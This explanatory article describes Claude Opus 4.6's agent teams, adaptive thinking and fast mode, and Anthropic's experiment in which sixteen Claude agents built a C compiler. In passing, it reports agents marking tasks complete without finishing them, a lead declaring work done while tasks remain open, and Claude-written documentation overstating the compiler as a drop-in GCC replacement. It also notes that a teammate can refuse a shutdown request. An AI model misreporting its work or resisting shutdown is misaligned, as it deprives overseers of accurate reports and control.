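# Agent teams, adaptive thinking and fast mode in Claude Opus 4.6

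## What did Anthropic release with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026?

The American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text), on 5 February 2026. The release included agent teams, which let several sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on one task and exchange messages. It also included adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether to reason before answering and for how long. Fast mode followed two days later and delivers the same model's output sooner at a higher price. In its announcement, Anthropic mainly presented the model as better at long tasks. It said the model plans more carefully, works more reliably in large codebases, and can keep working for longer without help.

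### How a coding agent works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At launch, Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that nearly everything counts toward this limit, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the files and messages so far, and the answer the model is writing. The model retains nothing between requests, so each new request has to include the whole history again. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect known as context rot.

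A model can only produce text by itself, so it acts through tool calls. A tool call is output that requests an operation, such as reading a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as new input. The software that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees is called a harness, and Anthropic describes Claude Code as one. Claude Code runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and it can use the project's files and any command the user could run there. It became generally available in May 2025, and six months later its sales had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, VentureBeat reported.

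Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests. The model runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result helps determine the next step, and a hard task may take dozens of steps. The cycle stops when the model replies in plain text without calling another tool. The model decides when to stop, and it can be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, gets back something that Claude believes works, and then decides what to prompt next.

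Extended thinking is reasoning that Claude writes before an answer or between tool calls. More thinking may give a better answer, but it takes longer, and Anthropic bills it as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. On Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, reasoning from earlier turns also stays in the conversation by default, so it takes up space in the context window and counts as input on every later request.

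Because each request resends the session's history, a long session would be very expensive without a prompt cache, which stores the processing of earlier input so that the provider doesn't have to repeat it. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the launch price of cached input as $0.50 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate, plus a charge for storage. If a session's history has reached 100,000 tokens, fifty more tool calls resend at least five million tokens, which cost $25 at the full rate and $2.50 at the cached rate, before the storage charge. Cached tokens still take up space in the context window.

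### What limited a long session

Before February 2026, a Claude Code session was essentially one agent. The developer blog codewithmukesh describes it as a single-threaded loop that calls the model, executes the tools, feeds back the results and repeats. The agent could not trace a bug in the database code and review the user interface at the same time.

Claude Code already had subagents, which a session starts for one job and which work in their own context windows. They greatly reduce how much the main session has to read. But a subagent returns its result only to the agent that requested it, as heise online's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams* points out, so two subagents working on either side of an interface could not agree on its design directly. A user could also open several full sessions side by side, but each began with an empty context window, and the user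 had to pass information between them.

A single agent also has only one context window, which can fill up. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, from September 2025, said that agents in commercial use often ran out of usable context. Developers then had to either cut the record of the agent's work or accept worse performance.

The second limit concerned thinking. Anthropic's announcement describes the earlier situation as a "binary choice" between extended thinking on and extended thinking off. That simplifies a little, since a developer who switched it on also had to set a thinking budget, the number of tokens Claude could use for reasoning in a given request. The developer had to pick this number before anyone knew how hard the request was. Coding sessions mix easy and hard requests, and a budget large enough for a fault that appears only under heavy load leaves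 room for a lot of pointless reasoning about a renamed variable. Developers could also set the effort level, which guides how much work Claude puts into a response. Anthropic had offered this control in beta with Opus 4.5 since 24 November 2025.

Speed was another problem. A model generates its output, including its reasoning, one token at a time, and an agent cannot take a step that depends on a result until that result is ready. A delay that would be minor in a single answer adds up over dozens of steps. Users in a hurry could choose a smaller model or allow less thinking, but either might make the code worse, and there was no way to pay only for faster output.

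### Three features in five days

The model, harness and default settings did not all change at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the release of Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking to 5 February. From that day, Anthropic recommended adaptive thinking for the model and deprecated the thinking budget, so code that used the budget still worked but developers should move away from it. The effort level left beta on the same day.

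Anthropic also released agent teams on 5 February, in version 2.1.32 of Claude Code. They were a research preview, Anthropic's label for a feature released early that may change or disappear, and they were off unless the user set an environment variable, a configuration value that a program reads when it starts. Anthropic warned in the changelog for that version that the feature was "token-intensive". Version 2.1.33, released a day later, fixed messaging for teammates that ran in tmux, a program that divides a terminal into several panes. Before that fix, it seems, some users had teams whose members could not message each other.

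Anthropic released fast mode on 7 February, also as a research preview. In Claude Code, users of version 2.1.36 could switch it on with the command `/fast`. Developers who sent requests directly to Anthropic had to join a waiting list.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, says adaptive thinking became the default in Claude Code on 9 February. He ties the change to the launch of Opus 4.6 four days earlier, and the changelog has no version from 9 February. The mode was probably available from the 5th and became Claude Code's default on the 9th. The four-day gap matters when comparing sessions from before and after the launch.

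The features also belong to different products. Agent teams are part of Claude Code. The model is the same one that works alone, and the software around it, called the harness, starts the sessions and passes the messages. The `/fast` command is also part of Claude Code, but the faster service behind it is sold through the API too, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude. Adaptive thinking and effort levels are features of the API itself, so any program that calls the model, including Claude Code, can set them. A test that calls Opus 4.6 through the API can therefore include adaptive thinking, but it does not measure Claude Code's agent teams.

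### More room for long tasks

Three other parts of the release dealt with the problem of context windows filling up. Anthropic raised the maximum output to 128,000 tokens, twice the limit of Opus 4.5. It also offered a context window of one million tokens in beta, the first for an Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Claude* that Opus 4.5 had a limit of 200,000. Finally, Anthropic added context compaction to the API, also in beta. When a conversation approaches a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model replaces the older material with a summary so that it can continue working.

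Compaction lets a conversation run longer but loses some of its detail. When Claude Code compacts its own conversations, the summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code but may omit precise instructions from early in the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions for every session, rather than rely on the conversation to preserve them.

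At first, prompts of more than 200,000 tokens cost $10 per million input tokens and $37.50 per million output tokens. On 13 March 2026, Anthropic ended the beta of the million-token context window and dropped the surcharge, so requests could use the full window at the standard rate.

Anthropic's evidence at launch that Opus 4.6 can use its long context was a retrieval test in which eight pieces of information are hidden in up to a million tokens of text. Opus 4.6 scored 76%, against 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model from September 2025. The gap is large, but most Opus buyers would have had a different predecessor in mind. Finding a passage is also easier than reasoning from many passages at once. On a test of such reasoning, the independent firm Artificial Analysis found Opus 4.6 somewhat weaker than Opus 4.5, as the DeepLearning.AI article reports. The model's ability to accept a million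 tokens does not mean it uses them all equally well, and a long coding task probably needs both retrieval and reasoning.

### Claims and advice at launch

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 had the top score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on coding work in a terminal. It also claimed that the model led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by about 144 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks in fields such as finance and law. According to VentureBeat, this lead means Opus 4.6 gets the better result about 70% of the time. The lead over Opus 4.5 was 190 points.

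Outside measurements put the model among the best of its day, but they give less support to Anthropic's phrase that it led "often by a wide margin". Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks it second among the 155 models that the research group tracked at the time, with a combined score of 156, against 152 for Opus 4.5 and 157 for an OpenAI model from December 2025. A four-point gain over a model less than three months old is still real progress, and it makes the new features harder to judge. A programmer who updated Claude Code that week got a better model and new ways of running it almost at once, so a faster or cleaner result might have come from either.

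Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 often thinks more deeply and rechecks its reasoning, which helps with hard problems but adds cost and delay on simple ones. At launch, Anthropic advised users who saw the model overthink a task to lower the effort level from high, the default, to medium. Adaptive thinking is meant to spare users that decision, but by Anthropic's own account, the model could not yet reliably judge how much thought a problem needed.

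The other recommendation was to use agent teams for work that splits into independent parts and consists mostly of reading, such as reviewing a codebase. Agents that only read cannot overwrite each other's changes. An Anthropic spokesperson described a more ambitious use to VentureBeat, with one agent working on a program's user interface, one on its API and one on a migration, each writing code and coordinating with the others. This is harder because a change to the API may break what the first agent has just built. The written recommendation was the safer one to follow for an untested feature.

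Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's best model on 16 April 2026, at the same price. Opus 5 followed on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Opus 5.5 cost less than Opus 4.6, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Since 9 November, Anthropic's strongest generally available model has been Claude Fable 5.2, which belongs to a separate, more expensive line. Opus 4.6 now ranks 37th on Epoch's list, which has grown to 240 models.

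## How does an agent team divide and coordinate a task?

An agent team consists of one Claude Code session that leads, several others that work for it, and a set of small files they use to coordinate. The leading session, or team lead, splits the job into tasks and starts the other sessions, which Anthropic calls teammates. Each teammate runs the same cycle of model calls and tool calls as a session that works alone. *Claude Code Multi-Agent Internals* (2026), an outside analysis of the software, traces subagents and teammates to the same function in the code. A teammate also gets a mailbox, a tool for sending messages, and access to a shared task list, and the lead automatically receives a notice when the teammate stops.

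The lead agent decides who should do what, and it assigns the work by writing prompts and calling tools. Claude Code has no separate scheduler for this, so the division of work is only as good as the lead's plan.

### Starting a team

The user first has to set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EXPERIMENTAL_AGENT_TEAMS` to 1 in the shell or a settings file. Without it, Claude Code creates no team files, and Claude neither starts nor proposes teammates, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The session must also be interactive. When a script runs Claude Code with nobody at the terminal, Claude can still start subagents but not teammates, so a scheduled nightly job, for example, can't use a team.

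The user then describes the task and the team in ordinary language. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer designing a command-line tool that tracks TODO comments asks for three teammates: one for user experience, one for technical architecture and one to play devil's advocate. Claude starts each teammate by calling the Agent tool, which also starts subagents, and giving it a name. Claude Code does not ask the user to confirm.

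Users can choose the number of teammates and their model, such as four teammates on the cheaper Sonnet with a lead on Opus. Otherwise, Claude picks the number, and the teammates normally run on the lead's model. A teammate keeps the model and fast mode setting it started with. It also inherits the lead's effort level by default. Since 3 November, however, a teammate on a different model from the lead uses the effort level saved for that model, or the model's default, according to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

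Each teammate starts with its own context window, which contains the project's CLAUDE.md instructions, the user's skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of work), the tools from any connected MCP servers (programs that link Claude to outside services), and a prompt from the lead. It doesn't include the lead's conversation. If a user has told the lead that some customers still depend on an old login route, a teammate will know this only if the lead mentions it in the prompt or the teammate reads it in CLAUDE.md or elsewhere.

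This is why Anthropic tells users to put task-specific details in the prompt. Its sample prompt for a security reviewer includes the folder to read, the topics to check, a request for severity ratings, and the fact that the application keeps its login tokens in httpOnly cookies, which scripts on a web page cannot read. Without that last detail, a reviewer might spend a long time on an attack that the cookies already prevent. Starting fresh also has an advantage, because the teammate doesn't carry over the lead's old search results and abandoned ideas. But each teammate has to read the relevant code itself, so the user may pay for several of them to read the same files.

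By default, teammates run in-process, meaning inside the lead's terminal, where a panel lists them and the user can select one to read its transcript or message it. Split-pane mode gives each teammate its own pane and requires tmux or the Mac terminal program iTerm2. Split panes don't work in the VS Code editor's built-in terminal, Windows Terminal or Ghostty.

The display mode also affects how Claude Code applies saved roles. Users can save a role such as "security reviewer" in a file and reuse it for subagents and teammates. Claude Code adds the role's text to its standard instructions for an in-process teammate, but replaces those instructions with the role's text for a teammate in a split pane. A role that works well in one mode may therefore work differently in the other.

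### The shared task list

The task list is a folder on the user's computer with one small file per task. *Claude Code Swarm Orchestration* (JayDoubleu, 2026) reproduced one such file four days before the release. The file is in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and holds the task's number, title, description, status and owner. It also lists the tasks that must finish before this one can start, under `blockedBy`, and the tasks waiting for it.

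A task can be pending, in progress or completed. The lead usually creates the tasks, and teammates update the status of each task as they work. An agent can mark a task as completed even if it wasn't done properly. To guard against this, users can attach a script that runs the tests before the status changes and blocks the change if they fail.

Dependencies control the order in which teammates can start tasks. Suppose task 1 is to build an API, task 2 is to build the page that uses it, and task 3 is to test the two together. The lead lists tasks 1 and 2 in task 3's `blockedBy` field. No teammate can claim task 3 until both are complete. Claude Code then unblocks it, and the next free teammate can claim it without instruction from the lead or the user.

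Dependencies prevent tasks from starting too early, but they also limit how many can run at once. One pattern in JayDoubleu's guide is a chain of five tasks (research, plan, implement, test and review), each starting only after the previous one finishes. Only one task is available at a time, so four of five teammates would have nothing to do. For sequential work like this, Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents.

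The lead can assign a task to a particular teammate, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next task that is pending, unowned and unblocked. Self-claiming balances the load without much planning, because a teammate with an easy task finishes sooner and claims another. It also creates a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two programs acts first.

If Claude Code did nothing to prevent the race, two teammates could claim the same task. Suppose worker-1 and worker-2 finish their current tasks at nearly the same moment, and both read the list and find task 4 pending with no owner. Worker-1 writes its name into the file and starts. A fraction of a second later, worker-2, relying on what it read earlier, replaces worker-1's name with its own and starts too. Both agents are now doing the task, though the file lists only worker-2 as its owner. If the task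 involves editing code, they may be changing the same files.

File locking closes this gap. A lock is a marker that only one program can hold at a time. *How Claude Code Agent Teams Actually Works*, which reconstructs an early version of the feature from its compiled code, describes the claim as a locked write that sets both the task's status and its owner. If worker-2 can't get the lock because worker-1 is claiming the task, worker-2 moves on to the next task. This is fully safe only if an agent checks, while holding the lock, that the task is still free. Otherwise, worker-2 could wait for the lock and then overwrite worker-1's name.

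### Messages, idling and shutdown

Each agent also has a mailbox, which is a JSON file in the team's folder. For a teammate named `security`, the file is `inboxes/security.json`. To send a message, an agent calls the SendMessage tool, and Claude Code adds an entry to the recipient's file. In the format that JayDoubleu documented, an entry contains the sender's name, the text, the time and whether the recipient has read it. Requests that the software itself has to act on, such as shutdown requests, go through the same file as structured data.

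Mailboxes need locks for a similar reason. If two teammates each read a mailbox with three messages, add a fourth and save the whole file, the second save erases the first teammate's message. *How Claude Code Agent Teams Actually Works* describes an early version in which Claude Code created a companion lock file during each write.

The same article suggests why Anthropic might have chosen files over a network connection or a database. A user can open a mailbox and read it, messages survive a crash, and the method works the same way whether teammates share a terminal or run in separate panes. The early version checked for new mail at regular intervals, which is slower than an instant notification, but the delay hardly matters because agents often work for many seconds or minutes before they have anything to report.

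Messages now arrive automatically, so the lead doesn't have to keep asking for updates. Claude Code reports a message as sent only if it has written the message to a file on disk, but the recipient may still be busy with something else. Claude Code also removes entries that don't fit the expected format.

When a teammate has no work left, it goes idle, and Claude Code notifies the lead. By October 2026 that notice included the teammate's final answer, or the error text if a failed request had stopped it. The pre-release notice included only the completed task and its status. JayDoubleu warned at the time that a teammate's ordinary output was invisible to the team, so the lead would not see a reviewer's report unless the reviewer sent it as a message.

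An idle teammate starts working again when it receives a new message. To end a teammate's session, the lead sends a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept, or refuse with a reason. In JayDoubleu's example of a refusal, the teammate asks for five more minutes to finish a task. A teammate completes its current request or tool call before it exits, so shutting down can take a while. When the lead's session ends, Claude Code deletes the team's folder but keeps the task list.

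### Teams and subagents

Subagents and teammates both let several agents work at once. Anthropic compares them on five points:

| | Subagents | Agent teams |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Context | Own context window; the result returns to the caller | Own context window; each teammate is an independent session |
| Communication | Report to the caller; named subagents can also message one another | Teammates message one another directly |
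| Coordination | The main agent manages all the work | Teammates coordinate through messages and a shared task list |
| Best for | Focused tasks where only the result matters | Complex work that needs discussion |
| Token cost | Lower | Higher |

As the first row shows, a normal subagent has its own context window, just as a teammate does. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the subagent starts with a fresh window and a written summary of its task, and does not see the main conversation. *How Claude Code Agent Teams Actually Works* makes the common mistake of saying that subagents share the parent's context window. It likens subagents to threads, which share memory inside one program, and teammates to separate programs.

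The higher cost of teams probably comes more from how teammates behave than from each one being a separate instance of Claude, which is Anthropic's explanation. A subagent also makes its own requests to the model, but it normally does one job and returns a result. A teammate stays available, reads and answers messages, checks the task list and takes on more work, all of which adds to a history that Claude Code resends with each request. Waiting can also raise the cost, because an in-process teammate's prompt cache lasts five minutes by default. A teammate that sits idle for ten minutes while another finishes has to process its history again at full price. Users can extend the cache to an hour, at a higher charge for storing it.

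In February, the clearest difference was that subagents could not message one another, which alexop.dev's *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026) called their one fundamental limitation. Now a subagent with the SendMessage tool receives a list of the session's other named agents when it starts, and can message any of them. The list does not update, so it omits agents that Claude names later. SendMessage works even with agent teams switched off, and since 17 March 2026 a message can also restart a stopped subagent. Separate sessions that the user opened by hand can exchange messages too.

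The main thing a team still adds over subagents is a shared list from which teammates can take work on their own. Subagents have gained an option that teams lack, called a fork, which inherits the whole conversation so far and reuses its prompt cache. If the work depends on an hour of discussion with the user, a fork starts with that discussion, while a teammate relies on the lead's summary of it.

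### Three reviewers on one change

In a code review example from Anthropic, the user asks for three teammates to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to the main code. The user assigns one to security, one to performance and one to test coverage, and asks all three to report their findings.

The lead turns this into three tasks and may add a fourth, writing the combined report, which depends on the other three. It starts three teammates with names such as `security`, `performance` and `tests`, and writes each a prompt with the pull request number and the points to check. In JayDoubleu's version of the exercise, the security reviewer's prompt lists places where an attacker could insert database commands or bypass the login, and the performance reviewer's lists repeated database queries, memory leaks and slow algorithms.

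Suppose the change adds a search page that pastes the user's text directly into a database query. All three teammates read the same code. The security reviewer reports that an attacker could type database commands into the search box. The performance reviewer notices that the page runs another query for every result it displays. The test reviewer finds that the only test searches for a single ordinary word. Each marks its task complete and goes idle, and the lead receives its findings with the idle notice.

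The lead then has to connect the findings from the three reports. Two findings concern the same query, so one rewrite can fix both, and the missing test should check the kind of input that the security reviewer described. A good combined report would put the security hole first, propose a query that treats the user's text as data and fetches all the results at once, and ask for a test with hostile input. If the lead only shortened the three reports, the developer who wrote the change would have to find these connections alone.

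Anthropic argues for splitting the review because a single reviewer tends to concentrate on one type of problem at a time. This justifies using several reviewers, but not necessarily a team. These three never had to talk to each other, so three subagents could have returned the same findings. According to Anthropic's guidance, subagents suit focused work where only the result matters. The team becomes useful if the security reviewer tells the test reviewer about the search box while both are still working, and the test reviewer then checks whether any other page has the same gap.

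### Five theories about one bug

Communication matters more in Anthropic's debugging example, where users report that an application exits after one message instead of staying connected. The Claude Code user asks for five teammates to each investigate a different hypothesis and try to disprove one another's theories, as in a scientific debate. The teammates record any consensus in a shared document.

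Using several agents to investigate a bug is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency of an early idea to influence later reasoning. An agent working alone may find a plausible cause, such as a timeout that is too short, and then read the rest of the code as evidence for it. It may also stop looking once the explanation seems good enough. Its context window makes this worse because the early theory and the reasoning for it remain there while the agent considers alternatives. Five agents with separate context windows can each start with a different theory, with instructions to look for evidence against the other theories.

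Anthropic concludes that the theory that survives the debate is much more likely to be the real cause. The mechanism is plausible, but the example includes no measurements. Five teammates running on the same model may overlook the same thing, and the real cause may not be among their five theories. Agents can also agree because one argues persuasively. It is safer to end the debate by having the winning teammate reproduce the crash, apply its fix and show that the application now stays connected.

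### Documented limits

A session has exactly one team, and the main session remains its lead throughout. The user can't promote a teammate to lead. Teammates can't start teammates of their own, although they can use subagents and wait for the results. Subagents can start further subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation.

If the user closes a session and later resumes it, Claude Code does not restore in-process teammates. The lead keeps the old conversation and may message teammates that no longer exist, so the user has to tell it to start new ones. The task list survives, but anything the lost teammates learned about the code is gone unless they sent it to the lead or saved it in a file. A task that a lost teammate had claimed probably still lists that teammate as its owner, so a new teammate looking for unowned work would skip it.

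Teammates also sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which leaves every dependent task blocked. *How Claude Code Agent Teams Actually Works* attributes such delays to the early version checking the files only at intervals, which could explain a short lag but not a task that stays open until someone notices. In that case the model has skipped the status update, and the user can check whether the work is done and correct the status by hand, or tell the lead to remind the teammate. The lead may also declare the job finished while tasks are still open, or start doing the tasks itself when it should be waiting.

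Two teammates editing the same file can overwrite each other's changes, which is the most damaging limit for people who write code with a team. The locks protect task files and mailboxes, but not the project's source code. If tasks 4 and 5 both require changes to `config.ts`, two teammates can claim them correctly and still overwrite each other's work. Anthropic's solution is to divide the job so that each teammate owns a different set of files. A subagent can avoid the problem by working in a separate copy of the repository, but if Claude requests a separate copy when starting an agent, Claude Code starts a subagent instead of a teammate.

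### Advice on size

There is no fixed maximum number of teammates. Anthropic advises starting with three to five for most work and giving each five or six tasks, so fifteen independent tasks would suit a team of three. It warns that token use grows in proportion to the number of teammates, that larger teams take more effort to coordinate, and that beyond some point more teammates add little speed. Anthropic cites no experiment that compares teams of different sizes. Sixteen Claude agents built a C compiler in one project, but they used a different harness, so the project doesn't show how large an agent team should be.

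Anthropic suggests dividing the work into self-contained tasks with a clear product, such as a function, a test file or a review. If a task is too small, creating, claiming and reporting it takes more effort than doing it. If it is too large, a teammate can spend a long time going in the wrong direction before anyone checks. *Claude Code Swarms*, an article on the developer Addy Osmani's website from the day of the release, contrasts a request to "build me an app", which it says will probably waste tokens, with a request for five API endpoints that follow a written specification. The endpoints are easier to share out because the lead doesn't have to design an app first, and every teammate would inherit any mistake in that design.

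### From February to October 2026

In the first version, the lead had to create and name a team before it could start any teammates. JayDoubleu's guide shows a `spawnTeam` command for this and a `cleanup` command, which failed if teammates were still active. *How Claude Code Agent Teams Actually Works* describes a TeamCreate tool for creating teams. By October both steps were automatic. With the feature enabled, Claude Code sets up the team's files at the start of every session, under a name based on the session ID.

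Later versions removed some controls. The early tools could broadcast a message to the whole team by writing it to every mailbox, but an agent now has to address each recipient separately. Delegate mode, which the user switched on with Shift+Tab, is also gone. It limited the lead to coordination tools, which stopped it from doing its teammates' work. In October, Anthropic's remedy for this problem was to tell the lead to wait for its teammates. That is a weaker safeguard, because the lead still has the tools to do the work itself.

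When agent teams are enabled, Claude can start a team that the user didn't ask for. Claude sometimes names a subagent so that it can send it messages later, and a subagent that Claude names from the main conversation normally starts as a teammate. This can raise the cost. It can also put other agents' work at risk. If the subagent's definition file specifies a separate copy of the repository, the teammate ignores that setting and works in the main session's folder, where it can overwrite other agents' changes.

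Setting the environment variable back to 0 stops this from the next subagent onward, without a restart, unless a company-wide or project setting overrides it. Most users don't need to change the variable, because agent teams were still off by default in October 2026, when Anthropic described them as experimental.

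## What did sixteen Claude agents achieve when they built a C compiler?

On 5 February 2026, the day it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published an experiment in which sixteen copies of the model wrote a C compiler. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini explains how he set up the agents and where they got stuck. He calls the approach "agent teams", but he did not use the Claude Code feature of that name. His agents had no lead and could not message each other.

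### What a compiler does

A compiler translates human-readable source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Compiling C takes four stages. A preprocessor inserts the contents of header files, which declare the functions a program uses from other code. The compiler proper turns the result into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler encodes those instructions in binary, and a linker joins the separately compiled files into one program. GCC, the standard compiler for Linux, dates from 1987.

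If a compiler translates one addition wrongly, the program may still run but print a wrong number. This kind of fault, called a miscompilation, can go unnoticed. The Linux kernel is a hard test for a compiler because so many files have to work together before the machine starts. The blog post *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) counts 2,844 C files in the default version of Linux 6.9 for ordinary PCs.

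### Sixteen agents without a lead

Carlini's harness was a short script that ran Claude Code in an endless loop, starting a new session with the same prompt each time the last one ended. The prompt described the problem and told Claude to break it into small pieces, track its work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. One agent accidentally ended its loop by running a command that kills every copy of the shell, including the one that kept restarting it.

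Each agent worked in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files. The agents shared their code through git, a program that records changes and merges work from different people. Each agent copied the shared repository into its container, changed the code, merged in the other agents' latest changes, and sent its own back. The changes often conflicted, but Claude usually reconciled them.

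An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it deleted its file, and the script started a new session in a fresh container.

Nobody assigned the work. Each agent usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, and the agents learned about each other's work only from the repository, which held the code, locks, and notes on progress and failed attempts. Carlini also ran Claude Code non-interactively, so the project could not have used the released agent teams feature. Benj Edwards (2026) wrongly describes it as a use of that feature in the Ars Technica article *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*. The experiment shows what parallel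 sessions can do with a git repository and good tests, but it cannot show whether a lead agent or messages between agents would have helped.

### What the $20,000 paid for

The agents spread two weeks of work over nearly 2,000 sessions, so no single agent had to keep all of it in its context window. The sessions used two billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens in total. The average session used about one million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens, cost $10, and lasted a little under three hours if all sixteen loops ran day and night.

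At the launch prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input would cost $10,000 and the output $3,500, for a total of $13,500. Carlini does not itemize his total, so the other $6,500 or so is unexplained. Charges for storing the prompt cache and the surcharge that then applied to very long prompts could account for some of it. Cached input could also account for some, if he left it out of the two billion tokens. If he included it, the input cost less than $10,000 because cached tokens are discounted, and the unexplained amount is larger.

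The agents wrote about 1,400 output tokens per line of the finished compiler. A line of 35 characters is about ten tokens, so nearly all the output must have been reasoning, tool calls, notes, tests and code that later sessions replaced.

Carlini says the project cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. Edwards points out that the $20,000 figure excludes the cost of training the model, Carlini's labor, and decades of work by the engineers who wrote the test suites and the reference compiler. Of these, Carlini's labor matters most to anyone who wants to repeat the project, but he doesn't say how many hours he put in.

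### The bug that stopped all sixteen

The work was easy to share at first because the test suite had hundreds of independent tests. Each agent could take a different failing test and fix the compiler until that test passed. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent moved on to a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua, and tried to get it to compile.

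The agents then got stuck trying to compile the Linux kernel. The kernel was a single pass-or-fail test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Running sixteen agents was no faster than running one, and it cost more. The lock files were little help because the agents could see only one problem to claim.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle, a reference that testers trust to give the right answer. The method works because C files compile separately, and a linker can combine files from two different compilers. It has four steps:

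1. The test harness randomly chooses some kernel files for Claude's compiler and compiles all the others, which are most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. It builds the kernel and tries to run it. If the kernel works, the chosen files are not the problem, and the agent can try a different selection.
3. If the kernel fails, the harness recompiles some of the chosen files with GCC and tries again. If the kernel now works, the fault was in the files that went back to GCC. If it still fails, at least one fault is in the files that remain.
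4. The harness repeats this until only a few suspects are left, and the agent looks for the bug that affects them.

Suppose an agent starts with 128 files, one of which Claude's compiler translates wrongly. The agent can find that file in seven builds by halving the group each time. Another agent with a different random selection will probably find a different file and a different bug. The kernel build had many faults from the beginning, but each agent had seen only the first.

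Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together. To find these pairs, Carlini had to add delta debugging, a technique that keeps removing parts of a failing case until only the parts needed for the failure remain.

Carlini devised this way of dividing the work and wrote the new test harness himself. A lead agent might have noticed that the others were all fixing the same bug, but it would still have needed a way to split the task. The method also requires an existing program that does the same job correctly, which most new software doesn't have.

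### Tests, logs and roles

Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback for the agents. He concluded that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. He collected good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests when he saw new kinds of mistakes. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which runs the tests on every change, and stricter rules against changes that broke working code.

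Test results also had to suit Claude's limited context window. Carlini advises printing a few lines at most and saving the rest to a log file. Each error should have the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that a simple text search finds both. The software should also calculate summary statistics in advance so that Claude doesn't have to recompute them.

Claude can't tell how much time has passed, and Carlini found that it would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. He added a `--fast` option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when a change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered far more tests than any one did.

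Carlini also gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, since language models often rewrite functions that already exist. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the programs it produced, the design of the Rust code, and the documentation. He reports no comparison with a group that lacked these roles. The compiled programs run slowly, so the agent responsible for their efficiency seems to have had limited success.

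### How well the compiler works

The finished compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite. It also compiled a version of the game Doom that ran, and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg.

On x86, Linux needs some 16-bit code to start, and this code has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The version from Claude's compiler took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. It does not have to do this on ARM or RISC-V. Claude's assembler and linker were still buggy at publication, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video.

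The project's GitHub page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, later listed a built-in assembler and linker as the default for every processor. It also lists PostgreSQL as passing all 237 regression tests with them. Claude wrote the page except for one paragraph, in which a human warns that nobody has validated the code and that the documentation may be false. The warning seems justified, since the page calls the compiler a drop-in replacement for GCC, but Carlini says it isn't one yet.

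Three days after the release, a blogger at harshanu.space tried to build Linux 6.9 for x86 with Claude's compiler. It compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and the build failed. This was one attempt, and Carlini's build may have succeeded because it used a different kernel configuration or compiler version.

Carlini acknowledges that the compiled programs are slow, and that even with every optimization on, they are less efficient than programs from GCC with every optimization off. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article from the hardware site Chips and Cheese, reports real measurements of eight standard benchmark programs on three processors. On average, the versions built with Claude's compiler performed more than 70% worse than GCC's.

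A test on harshanu.space found a larger slowdown: a set of SQLite operations took two hours and six minutes with Claude's compiler, against 10.3 seconds with GCC without optimization. One query accounts for about 98% of the two hours. Claude's compiler probably translated something wrongly, which made SQLite choose a much slower way to run that query, although it still gave the right answer. The author instead attributes the slowdown to small delays repeated over a billion steps, but if each step were a few times slower, the whole query would be only a few times slower too. GCC's version also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for a billion steps.

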